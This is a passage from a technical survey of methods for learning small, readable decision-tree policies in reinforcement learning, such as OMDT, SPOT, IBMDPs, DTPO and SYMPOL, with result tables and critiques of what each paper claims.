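Grand-Clément and colleagues summarise the benefit as up to 25% fewer excess deaths. In this table, the trees prevent 22% of the excess deaths under the state's rules, or about nine deaths. Restricting the policy to a readable tree results in between five and six more deaths than the unrestricted policy in this simulation.

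The state's rules hardly improve on first come, first served. More than 40% of the patients who would have been turned away under the rules at the start actually survived, because the hospitals had ventilators for them. Only 32.7% of all 807 patients survived, so turning people away at random would have been better at that point.

Adding the patient's age to the features increased the number of deaths. With 180 ventilators, trees that used age excluded 234 patients on average, compared with 192 for trees that used only the SOFA score. The more convincing of Grand-Clément and colleagues' two explanations is that extra features divide the same 807 patients among more states, which makes the estimated transition probabilities less accurate. They also suggest that age may be a poor predictor of death from COVID-19, but the survivors in their data were on average six years younger than the patients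 who died.

The size of the benefit in the simulation depends on the assumed death rate among patients who lose access to a ventilator, because no patient in the records lost access. The table uses 99%, while the clinicians on the team considered 90% or 95% realistic. Grand-Clément and colleagues report similar patterns for lower rates.

The comparison also favours the new trees, because the MDP's probabilities and the simulated cases both came from data on the same 807 patients, while the state's rules date from five years before the pandemic. The ranking might be different for patients in another city, or for patients who received the better treatments that came later.

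Even if the benefit is real, the study doesn't show how good the backward algorithm is at finding trees, because it doesn't compare the algorithm's trees with the best possible trees or with trees fitted to the optimal policy. The best possible trees might have been easy to find. SOFA scores run from 0 to 24, so one threshold for each of the three decisions gives about 14,000 combinations, few enough to try them all.

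### SPOT: one tree, improved repeatedly

SPOT is designed for problems in which the same tree applies at every step, so it can't work backwards through the periods. It alternates between evaluation and improvement, as policy iteration does:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its values.
2. Choose at random which parts of the tree may change in this round.
3. Find the tree with the highest score under the old values.
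4. Compute the new tree's own values and return to step 2.
5. When time runs out, output the tree with the highest return from any round.

Step 3, the restricted greedy step, maximises Σ w(s) Q(s, T′(s)) over the permitted trees T′. The Q values depend only on the model and the previous policy's values, which stay fixed during the step, so SPOT can compute them all before the search begins.

In OMDT, the flow constraints tie all the states together. SPOT fixes the values, so each state contributes w(s) times the Q value of its own action to the objective. Once the tree is given, that contribution doesn't depend on what happens in any other state. The states are connected only because they must all use the same tree.

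### Branching only on the tree

Xiong and colleagues first write the step as a mixed-integer linear program. Some variables describe the tree, specifying which nodes have a test, which feature and threshold each test uses, and which action each leaf takes. The others record each state's leaf and action. For a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, ten features and 13 actions, a tree of depth 3 has 188 variables for the tree and almost 86,000 for the states.

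SPOT uses *reduced-space branch and bound*, which splits only the ranges of the tree variables, to avoid branching on the 32,744 variables that assign states to leaves. The number of tree variables doesn't grow with the number of states.

The search needs an upper bound on the score for each set of trees. SPOT computes it by dropping the requirement that all states use the same tree. For each state, it takes the largest contribution to the score that any tree in the set can give, then adds these up. No single tree in the set can score higher, because its contribution at each state is at most the largest one.

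SPOT computes this bound without a solver. For each state, it lists the leaves that the state can still reach and the actions still allowed there, and takes the highest Q value. A tree of depth 3 requires checking at most 15 nodes per state. The states' contributions are independent, so they can be computed in parallel.

In the three-state example, suppose the old policy is AAA and every state has a weight of 1. The Q values of actions A and B are 6 and 4 in state 1, 6 and 10 in state 2, and 10 and 0 in state 3. The table shows the bounds for depth-1 trees. (SPOT may split the choices in a different order.)

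| Permitted trees | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all depth-1 trees | 6 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| test x ≤ 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| test x ≤ 1, right leaf takes A | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| test x ≤ 1, right leaf takes B | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| test x ≤ 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| test x ≤ 2, left leaf takes A | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| test x ≤ 2, left leaf takes B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |

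BBA is in the set in the last row and scores exactly 24. No other set has a bound above 22 once a leaf action is fixed, so BBA is the best tree for this step.

In the last row, states 1 and 2 can only take B, so their contributions of 4 and 10 are final. SPOT saves work by leaving such states out of the calculation in all further splits.

dtPAYNT relaxes the problem in much the same way, because its family MDP also lets each state choose any action that some tree in the set would take. But dtPAYNT bounds the true return, so it has to solve an MDP for every set. SPOT only has to add up numbers, because the old values already stand in for the future.

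### How fast one step is

Xiong and colleagues timed a single step at depth 3 on nine models, starting from a policy that takes the same action in every state. They solved the same problem directly with Gurobi, and with their own search on one processor core and on ten. The time limit was 14,800 seconds, just over four hours.

On the FireWire model, Gurobi took 11,528 seconds and the parallel search took 15.91, making it about 725 times faster. Using ten cores instead of one can speed up a search by at most about ten times, so most of the gain must come from the method. On a 7,958-state model of a shared communication channel, the parallel search took 43 seconds, while Gurobi didn't finish within the limit.

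None of the three methods finished on tic-tac-toe or on the tiger-and-antelope problem, which has only 625 states. This may be because the best action in a chase changes from one position to the next. The bound then stays high until the search has fixed most of the tree, because it still allows the best action in each state separately.

### Returns on nine models

A fast step is useful only if repeated steps lead to a good tree. Xiong and colleagues gave OMDT and SPOT an hour each on the same nine models. They also ran SPOT with a *warm start*, starting from the tree that OMDT finds in five minutes. The table shows normalised returns (0 for a random policy, 1 for the unrestricted optimum).

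| Model | States | OMDT, depth 3 | SPOT, depth 3 | SPOT with warm start, depth 3 | OMDT, depth 4 | SPOT, depth 4 | SPOT with warm start, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.754 | 0.833 | 0.835 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 | −1.006 | −1.001 | 0.390 |
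| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 | 0.805 | 0.923 | 0.814 |
| Shared channel, small | 1,038 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | −0.012 | 0.015 |
| Shared channel, large | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 | −0.012 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 | −0.010 | 0.637 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network, small | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
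| Wireless network, large | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

At depth 3, SPOT without a warm start does better than OMDT on five models and worse on four. With a warm start, it does better on five, ties on one and does worse on three, so the paper's statement that this version "consistently outperforms" both alternatives is too strong. At depth 4, SPOT does better than OMDT on seven models, with or without a warm start.

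The paper also reports the gains as percentages of OMDT's return, which can be misleading when that return is close to zero. On the small shared-channel model, the warm start raises the return from 0.0005 to 0.0029 at depth 3, a gain of 506%, and from 0.0002 to 0.0148 at depth 4, a gain of 6,101%. On both shared-channel models, every tree performs about as well as acting at random.

The percentages for FireWire, 1,202% at depth 3 and 6,517% at depth 4, are also calculated from baselines near zero. But here the improvement is substantial, reaching 0.64 out of a maximum of 1. SPOT also clearly outperforms OMDT at depth 4 on the large wireless network, partly because OMDT did much worse there than at depth 3.

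SPOT often misses better trees too. Every depth-3 tree is also allowed at depth 4, but SPOT's return on the small wireless network falls from 0.996 at depth 3 to 0.978 at depth 4. On the tiger-and-antelope problem at depth 3, the warm start lowers the return from 0.841 to 0.653. A method that always found the best tree would give the same return from any starting point. The paper doesn't report how much returns vary between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

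SPOT is compared only with OMDT. In tests by Vos and Verwer, VIPER reached 0.80 on tic-tac-toe with a depth-3 tree, while SPOT scored about −1 after an hour. The two experiments may not be strictly comparable, because OMDT's scores on this problem also differ between the papers. Still, comparing SPOT with VIPER and dtPAYNT would show more about how good its trees are.

Xiong and colleagues use the tiger-and-antelope problem to show that the trees are readable. Their depth-3 tree covers all 625 states with eight rules. For example, when the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is close enough, the tiger waits or moves vertically. They describe another rule as moving up when the tiger is below the antelope. But the test compares the tiger's height with 0.4, so the tiger can also move up when the antelope is below it.

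### What SPOT's guarantee covers

According to the abstract, Xiong and colleagues' approach "ensures that each iteration yields the optimal decision tree". That tree has the best score under the old values, but it may not have the highest return. In the three-state example with equal weights, exact steps alternate between AAA and BBA forever, and a faster solver would not end the cycle.

The paper's convergence result doesn't rule out such failures, because its proof relies on the closure condition. The restricted step can fail even when some tree within the limit is optimal. In Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem, the class contains an optimal policy, but the step can get stuck at a much worse one.

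The choice of weights creates another difficulty. Xiong and colleagues define w(s) as the old policy's visit frequency, which lets them interpret each step as a full step in the direction of the policy gradient. But a state that the old policy never visits then has a weight of zero, and the convergence result requires positive weights. In the experiments that measured returns, they set all weights to 1 "for simplicity", which makes the weights positive, but the gradient interpretation no longer applies. For the timing test, they used a softmax of the visit frequencies, which also makes every weight positive.

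In the experiments, the steps were also not guaranteed to be optimal. SPOT spent at most five minutes on each step and then used the best tree it had found, and it could change only some parts of the tree in each round.

### What helps in practice

SPOT returns the best tree from any round, so a bad step can't make it lose a good tree it found earlier. In the cycle between AAA and BBA, for example, it would return AAA. But this doesn't help if SPOT gets stuck before it finds a good tree.

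Limiting which parts of the tree can change makes each search smaller. In the experiments, each part was free to change with probability one half. Because the choice is random, the same tree can have different successors in different rounds, so the algorithm doesn't have to repeat a cycle. But limiting the changes doesn't help the algorithm leave a tree that already has the highest score, because that tree remains available in every round and still has the highest score when there are fewer alternatives.

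Exploration can help here because it changes the scores. When SPOT computes the old values in round l, it assumes that the policy departs from its chosen action with probability ε = 1/l. In Bhandari and Russo's problem, with a discount factor of 0.8 and equal weights, the step without exploration selects "always left", which has a total cost of 11, compared with 11.6 for "always right". With ε = 0.2, the totals are 13.1 for left and 12.8 for right, so the step moves to the optimal policy. The totals change order because the exploring policy sometimes stays on the right, where staying has zero cost, and this lowers the total cost from the right-hand state.

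In this problem, the algorithm can leave the bad policy only if ε is greater than 1/8, which is true only in the first seven rounds. If it reaches the bad policy later, there is too little exploration for it to leave. The right amount of exploration depends on the problem, and too much makes the values inaccurate for the tree that SPOT is trying to improve.

A user can sometimes tell that a result is good without any guarantee from the algorithm. No policy has a normalised return above 1, so SPOT's tree for the large wireless network, at 0.997, is close to optimal. For FireWire, SPOT's return of 0.638 may be the best that a depth-3 tree can achieve, or there may be a much better tree that SPOT didn't find. Unlike OMDT's solver, SPOT doesn't provide an upper bound on the return of small trees that could show which is true.

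## What can be done with only a simulator?

Many systems come without a list of transition probabilities. An engineer may have only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. OMDT, dtPAYNT and Xiong and colleagues' SPOT all need the full model, so they can't use a simulator directly.

With only a simulator, the user has to estimate a tree's return by running it. Suppose an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a tree succeeds about half the time. An average over 100 episodes then has a standard error of 0.05, and reducing the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 episodes. Running that many episodes per tree takes a lot of computation when there are millions of trees to compare. The runs also provide no information about states they don't reach. Someone who simulates AAA in the three-state example never observes the reward of 10 in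 state 3. Without a model, the user also can't solve a relaxed problem to get the upper bounds that let OMDT and dtPAYNT discard many trees at once.

One workaround is to estimate the probabilities from simulator runs and give the estimated model to one of the earlier methods. This is reasonable for a few hundred states. It becomes difficult when the features are continuous, such as the angle and speed of a pole, because the user must divide them into states and collect enough data for each.

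### Trying every tree on a deterministic system

If the system has no randomness, a single run from a given starting state gives a tree's exact return. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) uses this to search all small trees without a model. The user chooses a grid of thresholds for each feature, a limit on tree size and a list of starting states. The algorithm then runs the trees in order of size and keeps the best.

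With P possible tests, m actions and n tests in the tree, there are about Pⁿ × mⁿ⁺¹ trees of a given shape. The algorithm avoids running most of them by looking at how each run used the tree. Tests have the form x ≥ v, and the algorithm tries the thresholds v for a feature x in increasing order. For each node, it records the smallest value of x that has passed the current test in any run so far. The next threshold must be larger than this value.

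For example, if the current test is x ≥ 1 and the smallest value that passed it is 2.3, the test x ≥ 2 would send every recorded value to the same side as before. The tree would take the same actions, and a deterministic system would produce the same run. The algorithm therefore skips to x ≥ 3. If no value has passed the current test, raising the threshold can't change anything, so the algorithm drops the remaining thresholds for that feature.

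The three-state example is deterministic, so the rule applies to it. Suppose the grid has eight thresholds, from 1.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At depth 0, the search finds AAA with a return of 6. At depth 1, it runs only four trees:

| Test | Action if x is below | Action otherwise | States visited | Return | Smallest x that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 1.25 | A | B | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 |
| x ≥ 1.25 | B | A | 1 | 4 | none |
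| x ≥ 2.25 | A | B | 1, 2 | 6 | none |
| x ≥ 2.25 | B | A | 1 | 4 | none |

After the first two runs, the smallest value of x that passed the test is 2, so the search skips the thresholds 1.5, 1.75 and 2. With the test x ≥ 2.25, neither run reaches a state that passes, so the search also skips the last three thresholds. It therefore needs four runs instead of sixteen. No tree has a higher return than AAA, which is the smallest tree with a return of 6.

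The algorithm also saves time by ignoring any test whose two branches are identical, and by stopping a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one found. For example, if the best tree reaches the goal in 50 steps, a run that hasn't reached it after 49 steps can stop. Shorter runs also record fewer values, which lets the algorithm skip more thresholds.

Demirović and colleagues tested the search on three standard control problems. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, it rocks a car with a weak engine back and forth to get it up a hill, and in Pendulum, it swings a hanging arm upright. The table shows averages over ten repetitions for trees of depth 2.

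| Problem | Trees to run without skipping | Trees run with skipping | Time without skipping | Time with skipping | Time with skipping, 100 starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2.2 million | 49,000 | 3.1 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| MountainCar | 518,000 | 20,000 | 4.7 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Pendulum | 845,000 | 126,000 | 13.8 s | 3.2 s | 23.9 s |

Searching with a hundred starting states takes much less than a hundred times as long as searching with one, because the search discards a tree as soon as that tree does worse from any starting state than the best tree found so far does from its worst one.

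Searching for depth-3 trees is harder. On MountainCar, the search took about six seconds with five thresholds per feature and more than seven minutes with twenty. On CartPole, it took an average of 1,420 seconds with ten thresholds but only 10 seconds with fifteen, because the finer grid happened to contain a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps, and the search could stop when it found one.

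If the system is deterministic and has a finite set of actions, the final tree is the best among trees within the size limit that use thresholds on the grid. This holds only for the listed starting states and up to a fixed number of steps. A threshold between two grid points might be better, and the tree might fail from a starting state that isn't on the list. With several starting states, trees are compared by their worst run rather than their average return.

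The skipping rule also fails if the system is random, because a value may fall between two thresholds in one run even if none did in the previous run. The method therefore can't handle problems such as the frozen lake, which Demirović and colleagues leave to future work. They also don't compare their trees with those of other methods because, they say, no other method works under the same conditions.

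### Turning tests into actions

For random systems, a learning algorithm can build the tree as it acts. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) extends the original problem to the larger one that Kohler and colleagues later identified as partially observable. Each test becomes an action, and the policy's only inputs are a lower and an upper bound for each feature. A test tightens one of the bounds and gives a fixed reward ζ, usually a small penalty. An action from the original problem resets the bounds.

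To limit the number of tests, thresholds are fractions of the current interval. With one threshold per feature, the only possible test of a feature is at the midpoint of its interval. In the three-state example, x starts with the bounds 1 and 3, so the first test is x ≤ 2. If the answer is yes, the next possible test is x ≤ 1.5, which separates state 1 from state 2.

To read off the tree, one asks the trained policy what it does with the widest bounds. If it takes an ordinary action, the tree is a single leaf. If it runs a test, that test becomes the root, and one repeats the question with the bounds that follow from each answer. A policy for ABA would give these answers:

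| Bounds on x | Policy's choice | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | test x ≤ 2 | root |
| 1 to 2 | test x ≤ 1.5 | left child of the root |
| 1 to 1.5 | A | leaf for state 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | B | leaf for state 2 |
| 2 to 3 | A | leaf for state 3 |

The tree is an exact copy of the trained policy, even if the policy is a neural network, so nothing is lost in translation.

The testing reward ζ controls the size of the tree indirectly. An episode under ABA runs two tests in state 1, two in state 2 and one in state 3, so its total return is 10 + 5ζ. AAA runs no tests and its return is 6. The better policy is therefore ABA if ζ is above −0.8 and AAA if ζ is below −0.8. But ζ applies only to tests that episodes run, so a large subtree that episodes rarely reach barely lowers the average return. Someone who needs a tree of depth 3 has to add a separate limit on the number of tests in a row.

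### Learning when the bounds hide the state

Topin and colleagues had to change the learning algorithms to make this work. Q-learning, a standard method, learns action values from simulated steps. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. But in the wrapped problem, every ordinary action resets the bounds. The policy's input is "x is between 1 and 3" after both A in state 1 and B in state 2, so the next input doesn't show whether the action led to a good state.

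Their solution uses two sets of action values. The first depends only on the bounds and determines the policy's choices. The second also depends on the original state, which the simulator provides during training, and serves only to evaluate those choices. The learning target after a step is

reward + γ × Q_full(next state and bounds, the action that Q_bounds prefers)

Both sets of values move towards this target. After training, the second set is no longer needed.

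In the paper's experiments, this approach performed about as well as VIPER or better. On a small production-planning problem, both methods reached nearly the same reward, but the new method's trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER's.

Kohler and colleagues tested the approach more thoroughly in 2026 on a problem whose best tree can be worked out by hand, the four-cell grid in which a tree with the single test x ≤ 1 is optimal. Every action in the goal cell earns 1, and all other moves earn nothing. A test in the goal cell uses up a time step that could have earned this reward, so here ζ must be positive for the depth-1 tree to be optimal. With ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the paper's formulas give this tree a value of about 74, compared with about 50 for a single leaf that always moves right.

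Q-learning found the depth-1 tree in only about 3% of runs. On the ordinary grid, where the policy can use the agent's position, it found an optimal policy in about 50% of runs. Both rates cover many settings of the algorithm, including poor ones, so a well-chosen setting might do better on either problem. Q-learning also succeeded about half the time on the wrapped problem when the policy could use the original state, so adding tests to the list of actions wasn't the main difficulty.

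A second experiment used 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, with 100 runs for each. The most common result was a tree with no test, which never reaches the goal from two of the four cells. The algorithms did better with the second set of action values, which Topin and colleagues propose using, but they still didn't find the right tree reliably.

Learning did succeed on classification tasks, where the state is a data point, the action is a label, and the next data point is drawn at random regardless of the label. The learner still sees only the bounds and not the data point, but this does no harm because the policy doesn't affect which points lie within given bounds, so each label has a fixed average reward there. In the grid, by contrast, the policy's moves determine which cells it is likely to be in. Kohler and colleagues conclude that hidden information is the main reason for the failures.

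Approximation error in neural networks is probably another obstacle. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tried neural networks on classification tasks with just 16 data points, and the networks didn't consistently find the best tree. Kohler et al. traced most of the trouble to approximation errors. The successful runs in 2026 used tables, which don't have such errors but can't handle large problems.

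The 2026 paper also repeats the CartPole experiment of Topin and colleagues, who reported scores between 199 and 200 out of 200 with trees of depth 2. In the repetition, the best settings averaged 139 for one learning algorithm and 53 for the other. The most common trees repeated a single action or test forever. A typical tree learned by imitation scored 185. The original paper omits some details, such as how it limited the depth, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

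### Imitation or direct optimisation?

Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to focus on imitation, or on methods that adjust the tests and actions in a tree of fixed shape, rather than on algorithms that build a tree test by test. Their evidence supports this advice for the wrapped problem, but it doesn't show that imitation finds the best small tree, and their appendix contains a counterexample.

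In the grid, a teacher that breaks the tie in the goal cell by action order usually moves left there. Its policy then uses three different actions, which a depth-1 tree cannot reproduce because it has only two leaves. DAgger and VIPER returned the optimal tree much less often with this teacher than with one that broke ties at random, although both teachers were optimal. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree.

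Topin and colleagues designed a problem in which better tie-breaking wouldn't help. A vehicle drives 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane is safe but earns 10% less, and the other two have potholes, each of which subtracts 5 from the reward when hit. A large tree can encode where the potholes are and switch lanes in time, but a small tree can't, so it should stay in the safe lane and earn 45. VIPER copies the teacher's lane changes whatever the tree's depth, and the vehicle hits potholes wherever the copy is wrong. Direct optimisation earned more than VIPER at every depth tested.

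As with a full model, the argument for optimising the small tree directly is that only its own return measures what the user wants. Imitation has a further weakness with a simulator, because the teacher must also be learned and may be bad.

### DTPO: fit a new tree after each gradient step

Gradient methods improve a policy by making small changes in the direction that raises its return. They work well for neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with their parameters, but a tree's output changes in jumps. In the three-state example, moving a threshold from 1.3 to 1.4 changes nothing, while moving it from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the action in state 2.

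Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by computing the gradient for the tree's outputs and then fitting a new tree to the result. Their algorithm, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that chooses all actions with equal probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and record the states, actions and rewards.
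2. Estimate the *advantage* of each recorded action, Q(s, a) − V(s), with the help of a neural network that predicts V.
3. For each recorded state, shift the action probabilities a little towards actions with a positive advantage.
4. Fit a regression tree, which predicts numbers instead of labels, to the shifted probabilities.
5. Replace the old tree if the new one has a better score on the recorded data. Otherwise keep the old tree.

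Every ten rounds, DTPO makes a deterministic copy of the tree, in which each leaf takes its most probable action, and measures the copy's return. The copy with the highest return is the final policy. DTPO uses the neural network only during training, so a reader of the tree can ignore it.

The score in step 5 is the average of

(new probability of the action ÷ old probability) × advantage

over the recorded steps. The division corrects for how often the old tree took each action. What remains is the score of the restricted greedy step with visit weights, apart from a constant, so it has the same flaw and can approve a much worse tree, such as ABB when the current policy is close to AAA. Measuring the deterministic copies keeps such a tree from becoming the final result, but the rounds spent on it are wasted.

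Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 problems, with at most 16 leaves per tree. This time VIPER's teacher was a neural network trained by Q-learning. VIPER had the higher average return over three runs on ten problems, and DTPO on the other seven. The table shows some of the larger differences, along with the returns of two neural networks, the first trained like VIPER's teacher and the second by a gradient method.

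| Problem | VIPER | DTPO | Network, Q-learning | Network, gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozenlake 8x8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Frozenlake 12x12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

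On 3D navigation, VIPER had matched the unrestricted optimum when its teacher was exactly optimal. Here the teacher never learned to reach the goal, even though Vos and Verwer had made the problem easier, and VIPER's tree didn't reach it either. The gradient methods did badly on the largest frozen lake. The only reward is at the far side, so the methods get almost no information about which actions to change from a policy that rarely reaches it.

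In tic-tac-toe, however, VIPER had an almost perfect teacher and still did worse than DTPO, probably because a tree with 16 leaves can't copy such a teacher well.

DTPO needs a lot of data, about 15 million simulated steps in this experiment, because it builds a new tree from scratch in every round. A neural network keeps what it learned from earlier data in its parameters, but DTPO's new tree can retain the old tree's behaviour only if the latest data cover it, so some of that behaviour is lost when batches are small. VIPER used about the same number of steps, most of them to train the teacher.

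### SYMPOL: gradients through a hard tree

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which keeps one tree throughout and adjusts all its parts together. Each node stores a threshold and a score for every feature, and tests the feature with the highest score. Each leaf stores a preference for each action.

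When SYMPOL runs the tree, it rounds the result of each test so that a state goes either left or right. When it computes the gradient, it uses a *straight-through estimator*, which ignores this rounding. Suppose a node tests whether x is at least 1.8, and a state has x = 2. SYMPOL puts the difference of 0.2 into a smooth S-shaped function, which gives 0.55, and rounds this to 1, or "yes". For the gradient, it uses the slope of the smooth function, about 0.25, as if raising the threshold slightly would make the answer slightly less of a yes, but the answer does not change until the threshold passes 2. The slope is wrong at every point, but it usually indicates the direction in which a larger change would have an effect.

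The updates follow PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common gradient method for neural networks. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in one update. This limit protects a tree less well than a network, since one new test at the root can send many states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues therefore increase the amount of data collected between updates during training, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increase the data per gradient step at the same rate. In their experiments, removing any of these changes lowered the average result.

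The table shows average rewards over 25 test episodes for SYMPOL and for trees that a simplified version of VIPER trained to imitate a neural network.

| Problem | SYMPOL | Imitation, depth 5 | Imitation, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
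| Pendulum, continuous force | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

With redundant parts removed, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, slightly fewer than the imitation trees of depth 5 and far fewer than those of depth 8. SYMPOL's advantage on Pendulum is large. But in Vos and Verwer's experiments, imitation came close to the neural networks on Pendulum and clearly beat DTPO. Their version of Pendulum had only two actions instead of a continuous range, and a tree with few leaves can copy a two-action policy more easily. On the lunar lander, every tree fell far short of the network.

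Panda, Genest and Easwaran criticised straight-through estimators in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) because these estimators use one function to compute the tree's output and another to compute the gradient, and the errors can accumulate over the many updates of reinforcement learning. Their alternative, DTSemNet, is a neural network whose highest output always belongs to the action a corresponding hard tree would take, so ordinary gradient training of the network also trains the tree without approximation. They report that, on problems with up to ten actions and 32 features, DTSemNet matched neural networks and did much better than other trees trained by gradients or imitation.

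These trees are *oblique*, meaning each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A test such as "0.4 × position + 1.3 × angle > 0.2" is harder to understand than a test on the angle alone, and with 32 features, a test could have 32 weights. DTSemNet's results are therefore not directly comparable with those of trees that test one feature at a time.

### Local optima

Even an exact gradient can lead to the wrong tree. In the modified three-state example, the return of a mixture of AAA and BBA falls as BBA's share grows to 1/8, then rises. Gradient ascent from equal shares therefore leads to BBA, the best tree, but it leads to AAA if BBA's share starts below 1/8.

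Starting with equal probabilities, as DTPO does, helps in this case, but it isn't a general remedy, because the test also has to be right and all the leaves change at the same time. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that DTPO can get stuck in local optima and suggest more exploration. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that gradient training adjusts all the tests together, so it can avoid the mistakes that methods like CART make by fixing one test at a time. But adjusting them together in small steps can still stop at AAA.

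Rounding can also lower the return. In the original example, the mixture that returned 6.4 has the deterministic copy AAA, which returns 6. DTPO limits this loss by choosing among the deterministic copies based on their own returns, not those of the random policies they came from.

### When the simulator is too narrow

A policy can also earn the highest possible return in a simulator for the wrong reason. Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to train a tree policy on a small maze with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner. The policy solved the maze every time, but its tree never tested where the goal was. The policy kept an empty space on the agent's left, which amounted to following the wall, and avoided lava.

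When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks trained on the same maze failed in the same way, but the mistake was not easy to spot in their parameters beforehand. After training on mazes with random layouts, SYMPOL produced a tree that did test for the goal and solved the new mazes.

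## How much return does a small tree cost, and can people follow it?

The return lost to a size limit is the return of the unrestricted optimum minus the return of the best tree within the limit. In the three-state example, this loss is 4 at depth 1 (6 instead of 10) and zero at depth 2. A search that stops early loses more return. If a depth-1 search stopped at BBA, which returns 4, the result would be 6 below the optimum, with 4 lost to the size limit and 2 to stopping early. More computing time can recover only the 2 lost to stopping early.

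Until a search has finished, nobody knows the best small tree, so experiments often reveal only the total. An upper bound on the return of all small trees narrows the cost down:

unrestricted optimum − upper bound ≤ cost ≤ unrestricted optimum − return of the best tree found

In the example, when BBA is the best tree found so far and OMDT's first bound is 8.67, the return lost by using a small tree is between 1.33 and 6. When the search is complete, both limits equal 4.

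### What depth 3 costs on 13 problems

Vos and Verwer found depth-3 trees close to the unrestricted optimum on eight of their 13 problems, with normalised returns of at least 0.92. For each problem, the table shows the higher of OMDT's result after two hours and VIPER's result, since both methods produced trees of depth 3.

| Problem | Best depth-3 return | Proved optimal | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
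| 3D navigation, blackjack, inventory management, traffic intersection, XOR | 1.00 | yes | 0.00 |
| Frozenlake 4x4 | 0.96 | yes | 0.04 |
| Frozenlake 8x8 | 0.95 | yes | 0.05 |
| System administrator 1 | 0.92 | no | at most 0.08 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | no | at most 0.20 |
| System administrator, tree network | 0.70 | no | at most 0.30 |
| Frozenlake 12x12 | 0.68 | no | at most 0.32 |
| System administrator 2 | 0.59 | no | at most 0.41 |
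| Tiger and antelope | 0.52 | no | at most 0.48 |

Wherever the loss in return from using a small tree is known, it is at most 5% of the difference between a random policy and the unrestricted optimum. All the large gaps come from searches that ran out of time. But the solver finishes most easily when a small tree matches the unrestricted optimum, so the problems where it proved its tree optimal are mostly ones where limiting the tree's size loses little return. The true losses on the other six problems could be much higher.

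The best depth-3 tree loses 4% on Frozenlake 4x4, which has only 16 states. Taken strictly, this result from Vos and Verwer contradicts their conclusion that small problems involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability.

On the tiger-and-antelope problem, most of the gap was probably search error. Xiong and colleagues ran OMDT again for an hour and it scored 0.81 at depth 3, while their own method, SPOT, scored 0.84. If the two papers use the same scale, the small tree loses at most 0.16 in return, and search error caused at least two-thirds of the original gap. The scales may differ, though, because OMDT's score on tic-tac-toe was 0.43 in the first paper and −1.01 in the second.

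Frozenlake 12x12 is a better candidate for a real loss of return. Andriushchenko and colleagues list it, along with the second system administrator problem and a maze, among the models where a good tree needs more than eight levels. Their tool dtPAYNT didn't come close to the optimum on any of the three. But dtPAYNT's searches were also incomplete, so 0.32 is only an upper limit on the loss at depth 3.

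A depth-3 tree has eight leaves, so it can use at most eight different actions. This limit matters less than one might expect. In inventory management, which has 100 possible actions, a tree that uses at most eight of them matches the optimum. In tic-tac-toe, a depth-3 tree can choose from at most eight of the nine squares, but VIPER's tree still scored 0.80.

Whether a loss of a few percent is acceptable depends on what the return measures. In Grand-Clément and colleagues' ventilator simulation, the readable trees led to between five and six more deaths than the unrestricted policy. Some of that difference may come from the search rather than the limit on tree size, since nobody computed the best possible trees.

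### How many tests a given return needs

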